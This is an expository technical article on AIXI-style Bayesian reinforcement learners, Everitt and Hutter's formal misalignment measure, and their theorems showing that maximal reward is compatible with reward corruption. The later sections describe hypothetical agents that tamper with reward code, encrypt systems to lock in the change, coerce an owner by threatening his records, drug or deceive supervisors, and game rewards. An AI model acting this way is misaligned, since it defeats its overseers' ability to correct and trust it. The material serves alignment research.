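# When Reward Fails to Align General Bayesian Reinforcement Learners: Definitions and Impossibility Results

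## Agents that learn from a history of actions and percepts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs, called agents, that learn to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its designers arrange for reward to arrive when things go well, and the agent must learn which actions produce it without instructions for the task. A general Bayesian reinforcement learner is an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work, updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

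These agents matter to the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. When an ordinary system misbehaves, the cause may be too little computing power or a poor learning algorithm. An ideal Bayesian agent has neither weakness, so if it does something its designers did not want, the cause must lie in what maximizing reward requires or in the beliefs the agent started with.

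### The interaction loop

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, sets out the formal framework. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and it is the only information the agent has to act on. For a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, and the observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

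A policy gives, for every possible history, the probability of each next action. An environment gives, for every history and action, the probability of each next percept. We write μ for the true environment and ν for any candidate. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it fits a chess program well but a real machine badly, because the world contains the machine and can damage or alter it.

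An agent that runs forever could collect infinite reward under many policies, in which case total reward would not rank them. The standard remedy is discounting, which gives each step k a weight γₖ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onward. The usual choice is geometric, γₖ = γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps have just over 99 per cent of the remaining weight. A step's weight does not depend on when the agent considers it, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to change its plans.

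The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, is the discounted reward one should expect from then on:

```
V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E( γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …  |  h )
```

where π supplies the actions and ν the percepts. Leike keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1 as well, and assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts. Under these conditions every environment has an optimal policy. If the agent knew μ, finding that policy would be a matter of computation (the field calls this planning). The agent does not know μ.

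### Belief as a weighted average

In place of μ the agent has a countable class of candidate environments and a prior weight w(ν) above zero for each. Its mixture ξ is the weighted average of their predictions:

```
ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over ν of  w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)
```

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so an environment assigns them no probability. As the history grows, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate environment's weight by the probability it assigned to the observed percepts, then rescales the weights.

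Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0, and considers only two candidate environments. In environment A, the left lever gives 1 with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.3. In environment B, the probabilities are 0.4 for the left and 0.9 for the right. The agent starts with equal weights on A and B, pulls left and gets 1. Multiplying each weight by the probability of that reward gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The agent pulls left again and gets 0, which is more likely under B.

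| Moment | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After left pays 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| After left then pays 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

An agent that looked one step ahead would now switch to the right lever. One that plans further also considers what it would learn from a pull, because knowing which environment is real improves its later choices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes this as an implicit solution to the exploration problem, in which the Bayesian agent explores when the information is worth the reward it gives up, and stops once it is certain enough.

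Both candidates remain possible here because both are random. In a deterministic environment the next percept is certain, so a single mismatch eliminates a candidate. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates the updating in a browser, where an agent walks around a grid looking for a reward dispenser and each candidate puts the dispenser on a different tile. As the agent visits tiles, weight shifts from them to the unvisited ones. If the dispenser gives a reward three times in four, one visit without reward cuts a tile's weight relative to the unvisited tiles to a quarter of what it was.

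### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that results when the class contains every computable environment and simpler environments get more weight. The weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. The scheme goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on predicting sequences. Aslanides connects it with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. Program length depends on the programming language, and this seemingly harmless choice can do a good deal of damage.

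No algorithm can separate the programs that always produce a next percept from those that eventually stop, so AIXI's class has to include both, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Earlier authors interpreted the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find it equally natural to interpret the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next.

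To choose an action, AIXI goes through each one available and every percept that might follow. It weights each percept by its probability under ξ, adds the reward in that percept to the best it could achieve afterwards, and takes the action with the largest total. "The best it could achieve afterwards" has the same form one step later:

```
aₜ = argmax_a  Σ_e  ξ(e | h, a) · ( γₜ r(e)
         + max_a′  Σ_e′  ξ(e′ | h, a, e, a′) · ( γₜ₊₁ r(e′) + … ) )
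```

Here r(e) is the reward in percept e. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but can only predict its percepts. Each inner ξ conditions on the imagined history up to that point, so the plan accounts for what the agent would have learned by then. Reward enters the formula only as a number in the percept, and no term refers to a task, a designer or the condition of the world.

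AIXI is optimal on average. According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. AIXI is also incomputable. Leike proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's actions, although such a program exists for policies that fall short of AIXI's value by an arbitrarily small margin.

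### No visible state and no second chance

Textbook reinforcement learning mostly assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the latest percept and the chosen action alone determine the probabilities of the next percept. Textbooks therefore call the percept a "state", and an agent that sees the state needs no memory. Standard algorithms and their guarantees typically rely on visiting every state many times, and often on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Atari games, a popular test bed when Leike wrote, mostly fit these assumptions because nearly everything relevant is on the screen and the same game restarts after a loss.

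General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. The environment may have infinitely many states and show the agent only part of them. In Leike's example, a shopper at the supermarket can't see the shelves at home and has to remember what is missing. The history serves as the state, and since it gets longer at every step, the agent is never in the same situation twice. It can carry what it learns to new situations only through the weights it assigns to candidate environments.

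Irreversible mistakes matter more for what follows. A robot that destroys itself by driving off a cliff cannot use the experience to improve. In an environment with such traps, an agent cannot safely try every action, so it has to avoid some without ever having seen their consequences.

### What the agent provably learns

There is a real theorem in the agent's favour. Suppose the true environment μ belongs to the class. Then for any policy π, if the agent follows π, the value that ξ assigns to π converges to the value that π has in μ:

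```
V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0   as the history h grows
```

with probability one. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence; Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005.

The proof starts from the assumption that μ is in the class. Then ξ assigns every sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it, so every sequence that can occur under μ has positive probability under ξ. A general result on the merging of beliefs then implies that the two distributions over the entire future converge. Discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by no more than the two distributions do. The assumption that μ is in the class seems mild when the class contains every computable environment, but it can fail.

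The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose the agent considers two possible environments, C and D, and gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In both, pulling a white lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling a red lever always gives a reward of 1 in C, but in D the first pull breaks the machine, and the reward is 0 from then on. Always pulling the white lever has a value of 0.5, while switching to the red lever has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent never pulls the red lever. Because the white lever behaves identically in C and D, the weights never change. If C is the true environment, the agent predicts its own reward perfectly but permanently gets half the reward it could have had.

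More curiosity does not necessarily solve this problem, because an agent that pulled the red lever would lose everything if D were true. The agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes, but in a world with traps it may be right not to try the others.

### Observing and intervening

Some later results turn on the difference between seeing that something has happened and making it happen. Causal graphs keep the two apart. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, explain the notation with an example they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. The graph splits the joint probability into one factor per variable, each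 conditional on its direct causes:

```
P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call)
   = P(call | alarm) · P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) · P(earthquake) · P(burglar)
```

Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglar more likely than before. Someone who switches the alarm on by hand should not, although the company will call all the same. Pearl's do-operator captures the second case. Writing do(alarm = on) deletes the factor for the alarm and sets the alarm to "on" wherever else it appears:

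```
P(burglar, earthquake, call | do(alarm = on))
   = P(call | alarm = on) · P(earthquake) · P(burglar)
```

For a reinforcement learner, the nodes are the actions, the percepts and the hidden states of the world. The previous state and the current action cause the new state, the state causes the percept, and the policy and the history together cause the next action. Everitt and Hutter write the value of a policy as the expectation under ξ of the agent utility ũ, given do(π). Agent utility is the function of histories whose expected value the agent maximises. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, it is the discounted sum of rewards. The "do" means that the agent treats its own choice as an intervention and does not treat that choice as evidence about the world.

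Everitt and Hutter also give up the dualistic model. In their graphs, the agent's policy at each step has its own node, with arrows from earlier states and actions, because events in the world can alter the agent. The expression do(π₁ = π) means that the designers launch the agent with policy π, which events may later change. Setting the policy to π at every step rules out such changes.

### Three sources of reward

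In Leike's framework, the reward comes with the percept, and Leike explicitly sets aside the question of where it originates. That question is central to alignment, and Everitt and Hutter distinguish three arrangements.

The designers may program a reward function before launch, either by writing it by hand or by fitting it to data such as demonstrations of the task. Nobody corrects it once the agent is running. The function computes the reward from the agent's actions and observations, without access to the state of the world. Because the function is code inside the machine, the agent may be able to read it.

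A human may instead send the rewards, for example with a remote control that has a thumbs-up button for 1 and a thumbs-down button for 0. The person bases each reward on what they see, which the agent does not share. The agent also has no code to read, so it can only infer from experience how the person will respond.

The remaining arrangement combines the other two. A human supplies data while the agent operates. A component called a reward predictor learns from the data which situations deserve reward, then scores the agent's observations. The data can be richer than numbers, such as demonstrations or statements that one outcome is better than another. If the data are numbers and the predictor passes them on unchanged, the arrangement is the same as the human with the remote control.

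An agent that maximises the reward signal chooses actions by the same rule in all three cases. The cases differ in what comes between the state of the world and the reward number in the percept, and so in what an action could interfere with.

### Why theorists study an agent that nobody can build

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They study Bayesian agents because the theory of Bayesian learning is powerful and consistent, and because intelligent agents have an incentive to move closer to the Bayesian ideal. They also draw a loose comparison with neural networks, in which a network's possible settings correspond to the class of environments and its built-in tendencies correspond to the prior. But networks do not update according to Bayes' rule, and Everitt and Hutter warn against drawing overly strong conclusions about practical agents from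 Bayesian results. Leike similarly treats AIXI as a description of a strong AI that omits the details of its algorithm, not as a method for building one.

Recent work uses AIXI in much the same way. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat it as the formal upper limit of machine intelligence and use it to bound future systems from above, whereas forecasters extrapolate from present ones. They suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation to AIXI's predictor, and that adding planning would supply the rest, but they call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. One defect they list is that AIXI is incomputable, so it falls outside its own class of environments and cannot represent itself as part of the world. They cite a 2025 extension that addresses this. Whether trained systems come to resemble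 AIXI is a separate dispute.

Wyeth and Hutter return to AIXI because of alignment. They argue that AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. So they replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, which a user could in principle specify, and prove that an optimal policy exists whenever that function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t and nothing discounts the future. Waiting one more step is then always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

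## How misalignment is defined and measured

An agent can maximise any suitable function of histories, but its designers care about the world, which a history records only partially. A definition of misalignment therefore has to relate histories to the world. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) informally posed the problem of how designers can create agents that behave as the user intends. In the same year, Everitt and Hutter proposed a formal measure of how far an agent's goal departs from its designer's.

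### From world states to histories

The designer may be a person, a country or an organisation. Everitt and Hutter assume that it has a true utility function u, which gives a number to every infinite sequence of world states. The agent utility ũ gives a number to every infinite history. Nobody can subtract one from the other directly, because they take different inputs and many sequences of states can lie behind the same history. So Everitt and Hutter first convert u into a function of histories. Write û for the result:

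```
û(h) = E_μ[ u(s₁ s₂ s₃ …) | h ]
```

For a history h, û is the average true utility of the state sequences that could have produced h, weighted by their probability in the true environment μ. Suppose a cleaning robot's history ends with pictures of a spotless floor. In four out of five such cases the room is clean, which is worth 10 to the designer. In the fifth, the robot has pushed the dirt under a rug, which is worth 0. Then û is 8 whether or not the room is actually clean.

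Misalignment is the expected absolute difference between the two functions when the designers launch the agent with policy π:

```
misalignment = E_μ[ |û(h) − ũ(h)| ]   given do(π₁ = π)
```

Everitt and Hutter justify the conversion by saying that alignment concerns whether the agent pursues true utility given its knowledge of the environment. But the formula averages over μ, which the agent does not know, and the agent's beliefs ξ affect the result only through its choice of policy. An agent with the right goal and badly wrong beliefs therefore has zero misalignment, however much damage it does.

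The existence of u is a strong assumption. Everitt and Hutter concede that designers do not fully know their own preferences. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, note that people's short-term and long-term values conflict, as when athletes suffer now to do well later. They instead define a group of systems as aligned if each gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted selfishly. That definition still requires a way to measure each member's gain, so inconsistent preferences are a problem for it too, and Brcic and Yampolskiy leave that problem open.

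Utility functions also have no natural scale. Doubling all of a function's values or adding 5 to each doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it would change the difference between û and ũ. Everitt and Hutter therefore shift and rescale both functions so that each has mean 0 and variance 1.

### A robot that covers its sensor

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if its sensor detects no dirt, and slightly less for each speck it detects. Even a clean room has a few specks, so cleaning earns 0.9 and covering the sensor earns 1. For now, assume that "room cleaned" and "sensor covered" are the only possible histories and that some reference policy produces each half the time.

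The agent's rewards have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so they normalise to −1 for the clean room and +1 for the covered sensor. The designer values the clean room at 10 and the covered sensor at 0. These values have a mean and standard deviation of 5, so they normalise to +1 and −1. A robot that always covers its sensor has an agent utility of 1 and a true utility of −1, so its misalignment is 2.

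Everitt and Hutter also define an agent's true value and its μ-intelligence. True value is the agent's expected true utility, which roughly measures how much good it does the designer. μ-intelligence is the agent's expected agent utility in the true environment. Legg–Hutter intelligence is similar but replaces μ with a simplicity-weighted mixture of computable environments, so more general agents score higher. Building facts about the actual environment into an agent typically raises its μ-intelligence but leaves its Legg–Hutter intelligence the same or lower.

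An inequality connects the three quantities:

```
true value  ≥  μ-intelligence − misalignment
```

For the sensor-covering robot, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 = −1. Its true value is also −1, so the bound is tight. The proof takes four lines, with every expectation under μ and do(π₁ = π):

```
true value = E[u] = E[û]
           = E[ũ] − E[ũ − û]
           ≥ E[ũ] − E[|ũ − û|]
           = μ-intelligence − misalignment
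```

The first line uses the law of total expectation, since averaging u within each history and then across histories gives the same result as averaging it all at once. Everitt and Hutter's proof has a small gap, because it computes û under do(π₁ = π) while their definition of û does not include a policy. The two versions of û agree if nothing can alter the agent. If events can alter it, an action that is unlikely under π is evidence about the state that caused it, so û can depend on π. Adding do(π₁ = π) to the definition of û fixes this.

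Only the third line loosens the bound, which is exact when the agent values every history it brings about at least as highly as the designer does. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that true value is at most μ-intelligence plus misalignment.

### Useful agents with the wrong goal

Keep the robot's utility function and change only its behaviour:

| Behaviour | μ-intelligence | Misalignment | Lower bound | True value |
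|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always covers the sensor | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Covers or cleans at random | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Always cleans | −1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The robot in the last row has the wrong goal, but it pursues that goal so badly that its behaviour suits the designer perfectly. Everitt and Hutter accept that a misaligned agent can be useful in this way. They thought most AI systems of 2018 were examples, because their reward functions would serve the designers badly if optimised to the extreme, but limited intelligence and physical restrictions kept the systems useful. They did not expect this to work for highly intelligent agents, because they thought the true value of such agents would probably fall rapidly as misalignment grew.

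The inequality does not establish that last claim. More misalignment lowers the lower bound on true value and raises the upper bound, so true value need not fall. The argument for the claim is informal. Humans would approve of only a small fraction of the things a powerful system could do, so a slightly wrong goal is likely to lead to something they would not approve of. Also, by Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

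### Which policy sets the scale

The example used a reference policy to supply the means and variances. Everitt and Hutter write the normalising expectations under μ alone and never say which policy generates the histories. Their μ models the agent's actions only after someone specifies the agent's initial policy, or a probability for each possible initial policy.

Normalising the utility functions under the agent's own policy would make the inequality trivial, even though misalignment is itself an expectation under that policy. Both utility functions would have a mean of 0 under the agent's actual behaviour, so every agent would have a true value of 0 and a μ-intelligence of 0. The inequality would then reduce to 0 being at least as large as a number that is never positive. The sensor-covering robot could not be normalised at all, because it produces one outcome with certainty, so the variance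 is 0 and cannot be rescaled to 1.

A fixed reference policy avoids both problems. It also gives true value a plain meaning, because a positive number tells the designer that the agent does better than the reference policy would. The trouble is that the choice of reference changes the results. If the reference policy covers the sensor with probability q, a robot that always covers it has a misalignment of 2√((1−q)/q):

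| How often the reference policy covers the sensor | μ-intelligence | Misalignment | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The robot, the room and both sets of preferences are the same in all three rows. A misalignment of 2 therefore means little on its own, and agents can be meaningfully compared only if they are measured against the same reference policy.

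### Disagreement counts only on the path the agent takes

The example can be extended with a third possible history, "room left dirty", which earns no reward and is worth nothing to the designer. Cleaning still earns a reward of 0.9, and covering the sensor still earns 1. In this version, the reference policy covers the sensor 1% of the time and otherwise cleans or leaves the room dirty with equal probability.

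Under the reference policy, the reward looks like an excellent guide to what the designer wants. Its correlation with true utility is 0.98, and an agent that follows the policy has a misalignment of about 0.04. A high correlation always keeps misalignment low under this policy, because misalignment cannot exceed √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Here that bound is 0.22.

No such limit applies once the agent does something else. A robot that always covers its sensor has a misalignment of 2.20, because it spends all its time in the one situation where reward and true utility come apart. This is Goodhart's law in miniature. A robot with exactly the same utility function that always cleans has a misalignment of 0.02. (In the two-history example it was 2. Once a dirty room is possible, cleaning looks good to the agent as well as to the designer.)

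The definition measures an agent's goal and behaviour together. This fits poorly with Everitt and Hutter's claim that the systems of 2018 are misaligned because those systems' reward functions would do badly if optimised to the extreme. Under their definition, a system too weak to find the loophole can have almost no misalignment, since the histories on which its goal and the designer's diverge never occur. A low misalignment score for a weak agent is therefore no evidence that the same reward function would be safe in a stronger one.

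### Goals that may change

The definition also misses another kind of failure. Suppose the robot in the two-history example has an agent utility equal to the true utility, so it aims for a clean room. An automatic software update has a 30 per cent chance of replacing this goal with one that favours a covered sensor. The robot could block the update but lets it through, because its model of the world does not include the possibility that its goal will change.

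The agent's misalignment is 0 either way, because the definition compares û with the utility function the agent had at launch, and those two agree on every history, including the bad ones. However, μ-intelligence falls from 1 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and true value falls with it.

Everitt and Hutter define meta-misalignment as a lack of desire to stay aligned. It can come from the agent's beliefs, the class of environments it considers, or the way it calculates value. They think it is often much worse than an accident in which an agent wrecks its own sensors or motors. A robot with an altered goal may work against its original goal, whereas a wrecked robot leaves the world roughly as it would have been without a robot.

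According to the paper, such an agent can be called incompetent, because it fails to maximise its own utility function, or its conduct can be taken to reveal indifference to what it will want later. The paper notes that decision theorists have long known that one agent can have several rational representations.

Indifference can also be useful, because a robot that does not block harmful updates will not block helpful ones either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) calls a system weakly corrigible if the agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. Whether such indifference is a defect depends on who is likely to make the changes, which neither misalignment nor μ-intelligence measures.

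It also depends on what counts as a change to the agent. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the 2018 report for the Alignment Newsletter, gave the example of waking up refreshed and better able to do intellectual work. One could model that as a corruption of his policy, or as a fixed policy that takes his tiredness as an input. He worried that the guarantees from this kind of analysis depend heavily on such modelling choices. The objection applies especially to meta-misalignment, because under the second description the policy never changes and the agent has nothing to preserve.

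### What became of the definition

The 2018 document is a technical report that was not peer reviewed, and a couple of its sentences are unfinished, but it won first place in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize. Its front page now has a note that the 2019 paper supersedes it.

Even the 2018 report makes little use of the measure after stating the inequality. The theorems in its appendix concern which histories are optimal and which incentives an agent has, and none calculates or bounds misalignment. To find problems, Everitt and Hutter draw a causal graph of the agent and its environment and examine each node. For a function, such as the reward function, they ask whether the designers could have misspecified it, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent's actions or other causes could modify it. For a signal or a state, they ask whether it could be misleading or whether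 something could alter it inappropriately. They acknowledge that the method assumes an objective division into time steps, actions and observations, and that subtle errors may arise if the agent's division differs from the designer's.

The 2019 paper sets up its problem without the measure. It notes that agent reward may not coincide with user utility, then turns directly to incentives, and its table of contents lists no section on measuring misalignment. In a later version under the same title, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) separate the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The gap between the two could serve as a similar measure, but their definitions concern the agent's goals in influencing its reward process. Judging by these papers, its authors seem to have started with the 2018 definition and later dropped it.

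### Incentives and regret as alternatives

The criterion that replaced it is whether the agent could gain by tampering. Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for the quantity it maximises. The agent has a tampering incentive for a node X if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions to X, so that it can influence X, and another chain leads from X to its reward without passing through any of its later actions.

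The second condition separates control from information. If a robot uses its camera only to steer, the picture affects reward only through the robot's actions, so the robot benefits from an accurate picture. If the reward also depends directly on the picture, the robot may benefit from a false one.

Taken literally, the two conditions also hold for the cleanliness of the room, which the designer wants the robot to influence, so a person still has to say which nodes the agent should leave alone. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that what counts as tampering with the reward function depends on what the designers treat as the reward function and on the conditions they expect to hold. They add that a diagram can prove only that such a goal is absent, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the effect could be zero.

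Under this criterion, misalignment can be identified from the agent's situation, before the agent misbehaves. Everitt and Hutter chose it because incentives give a clear indication of how agents will behave as they become more capable.

Another measure of misalignment is worst-case regret in true reward, which is based on outcomes. An agent's regret is the true reward it gives up compared with the best policy for its environment. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss across a class of environments, so an agent fails if it does badly in just one of them. The 2017 theorems on corrupted reward signals use this criterion.

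Regret also includes losses unrelated to alignment. Take the earlier machine, whose white lever always pays 0.5 and whose red lever pays 1 in environment C but breaks the machine in D. The reward is accurate and the agent has exactly the right goal. It still has a regret of 0.5 in C if it always pulls the white lever, or 0.5 in D if it pulls the red one. Choosing one lever at random and always pulling it lowers the worst-case regret to 0.25, the minimum for any policy.

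The conversion from states to histories also needs care here. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an online essay, deals with Bayesian regret, which compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Rewriting a hidden reward in terms the agent can observe preserves expected utility but not this kind of regret, because the reference agent then has to compute its rewards as if it did not know the environment. Everitt and Hutter's û avoids the problem by using μ itself, so an agent that is still learning μ cannot compute û.

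Some simple cases meet one criterion but not another, and one of these cases is real. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by going round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats. The agent exploited a badly chosen reward function without changing it, which Everitt and Hutter call reward gaming, as distinct from tampering.

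| Case | Misalignment | Regret in this environment | Tampering incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot covers its sensor for reward | High | High | Yes |
| Boat circles for points instead of racing | High | High | No, if it cannot alter the score |
| Robot has the right goal but false beliefs, and leaves the room dirty | None | High | No |
| Robot cleans, unaware that covering the sensor pays more | Low | None | Yes |

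The criteria also require designers to know different things. Calculating misalignment or regret requires the true utility or true reward, and a designer who could write that down in full would have less need of a substitute. The incentive test requires only a diagram, which the designer can draw by judging what can influence what. It is therefore the easiest of the three to run before launch, but it is also the one that the boat would pass.

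## Why maximal reward is compatible with any corruption

An ordinary reinforcement learner values a history only for the rewards in it. Each reward is at most 1, so a history in which every reward is 1 has the highest possible value. Everitt and Hutter state this as three theorems, one for each source of reward, and list the corruptions that don't affect the result. Corruption here means any unintended change to the reward signal or to whatever produces it, including the agent's observations and the human supervisor.

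### Three theorems with one proof

Each theorem concerns the full record of a run, which includes things the agent may never see, such as the condition of the human who rewards it. Any record with a reward of 1 at every step maximises the discounted sum of rewards, no matter which of the listed corruptions occurred.

| Theorem | Source of reward | Corruptions that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
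| 19 | Function programmed before launch | Observations, reward signal, reward function, the agent's policy |
| 21 | Human | The agent's observations, reward signal, the human, the human's observations, the agent's policy |
| 22 | Predictor that learns from human data | Everything listed for Theorem 21, plus the predictor and its training data |

The same proof works for all three:

```
γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …  ≤  γ + γ² + γ³ + …      because every rₖ ≤ 1
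```

The two sides are equal when every reward is 1, whatever causes the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 99. An honest run that earns 0.9 at every step is worth 89.1, less than a corrupt run that earns 1 at every step. An honest run that also earns 1 at every step is worth the same as the corrupt one.

The mathematics is nearly trivial. The important part is the causal graphs behind the theorems, which show how many separate routes lead to a reward of 1.

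### Where programmed reward can go wrong

The designers of a programmed reward function intend the agent's actions to affect reward only by changing the state of the world. But actions may also affect the observation, the function or the reward signal directly. Everitt and Hutter model each of these side effects with a corruption function C, which depends on the current state and action and normally leaves its input unchanged:

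```
observation:       oₜ = C_o( Oₜ(sₜ) )
reward function:   Rₜ = C_R( Rₜ₋₁ )
reward signal:     rₜ = C_r( Rₜ(a₁o₁ … aₜoₜ) )
```

Here Oₜ is the observation function, such as a camera and its software, which an action can also alter.

In the main scenario, an automated system administrator monitors a computer network, blocks attacks and installs security patches. Its carefully written reward function accounts for both the system's performance and its integrity. While examining a suspicious process, the program notices a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It finds that changing the variable raises its reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

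The scenario is hypothetical, but the term "wireheading" comes from real experiments in the 1950s, in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes.

Corrupting the signal changes the reward for one step, but corrupting the reward function can have a lasting effect. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that makes the function always return the maximum reward. An agent that rewrites its own code to improve itself might accidentally damage the function. The function can also be wrong from the start. In the video game *Road Runner*, one real agent preferred being killed at the end of the first level to playing the harder second level.

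At the observation node, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could short-circuit its cameras. A factory robot could put up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function wrongly register the job as finished. Observations can also mislead without any tampering, as when a vacuum cleaner points its sensor at the clean part of a room. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

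### Where human reward can go wrong

Replacing the function with a human removes the code that the agent could rewrite. The agent also no longer benefits from corrupting its own observations, because the human relies on what they see themselves. The graph has new nodes for the human and the human's observations, and the agent's actions may affect both.

In Everitt and Hutter's scenario, the owner of a household robot rewards it with a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint. The rewards travel over a secure, encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if the power drops at its charging outlet.

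The reward signal is never corrupted in this scenario, since the owner actually presses the button each time. The problem is using the owner as a reward function, because a person under threat gives high rewards in situations they dislike. Encryption protects only one arrow of the graph, so the others can still be corrupted.

An agent could also give its supervisor a drag that makes people approve of anything, or plant false memories of good deeds that the supervisor has yet to reward. It could corrupt what the supervisor sees by inserting flattering stories into their news feed. In one real case of a misleading view, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it looked, to a non-expert, as if it was holding the object. A robot whose reward button is on its head might get reward just by banging its head against a wall.

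Everitt and Hutter say many people think deceiving the supervisor does harm even if the supervisor ends up happy. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that gives its user any experience they want.

### Why a penalty for corruption may not help

Theorem 19 holds even for a reward function that punishes corruption, because a record in which every reward is 1 is still maximal if the agent replaced the function along the way.

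In the model, an action at step t can change the reward function before the reward for step t is computed, so the old function never scores the action that changed it. Similarly, Theorem 21 holds even if the human originally punished corruption, because the agent may have changed or coerced the human.

Suppose instead that the old reward function scores the act of tampering before the function disappears. The system administrator earns 0.9 per step for honest work, while tampering brings a reward of 0 for one step and 1 at every step afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and the current step undiscounted, honest work is worth 90 and tampering is worth 99, so the penalty is too small to deter tampering. If rewards could go below zero, a penalty of more than 9 at that step would make honest work the better choice, provided that the function detects the tampering and the agent can't avoid the penalty.

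Everitt and Hutter therefore limit their conclusion to agents that are highly capable of causing corruption. A penalty may still deter an agent that can cover a camera but can't rewrite its reward function. They propose having the agent score its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by replacing that function.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rank complete records, but an agent chooses a policy by its expected reward under the agent's beliefs. A Bayesian reward maximiser chooses corruption only if some available action leads to it and the agent assigns that route enough probability. The theorems establish neither condition, and they would hold even in a world where no action could corrupt anything.

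An environment in which some action makes every later reward 1 is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's class of environments. AIXI could give this environment weight and plan accordingly without any concept of corruption. This is possible even though AIXI sees itself as separate from the world and, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), believes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that a capable agent may well come to believe in such a route to maximal reward.

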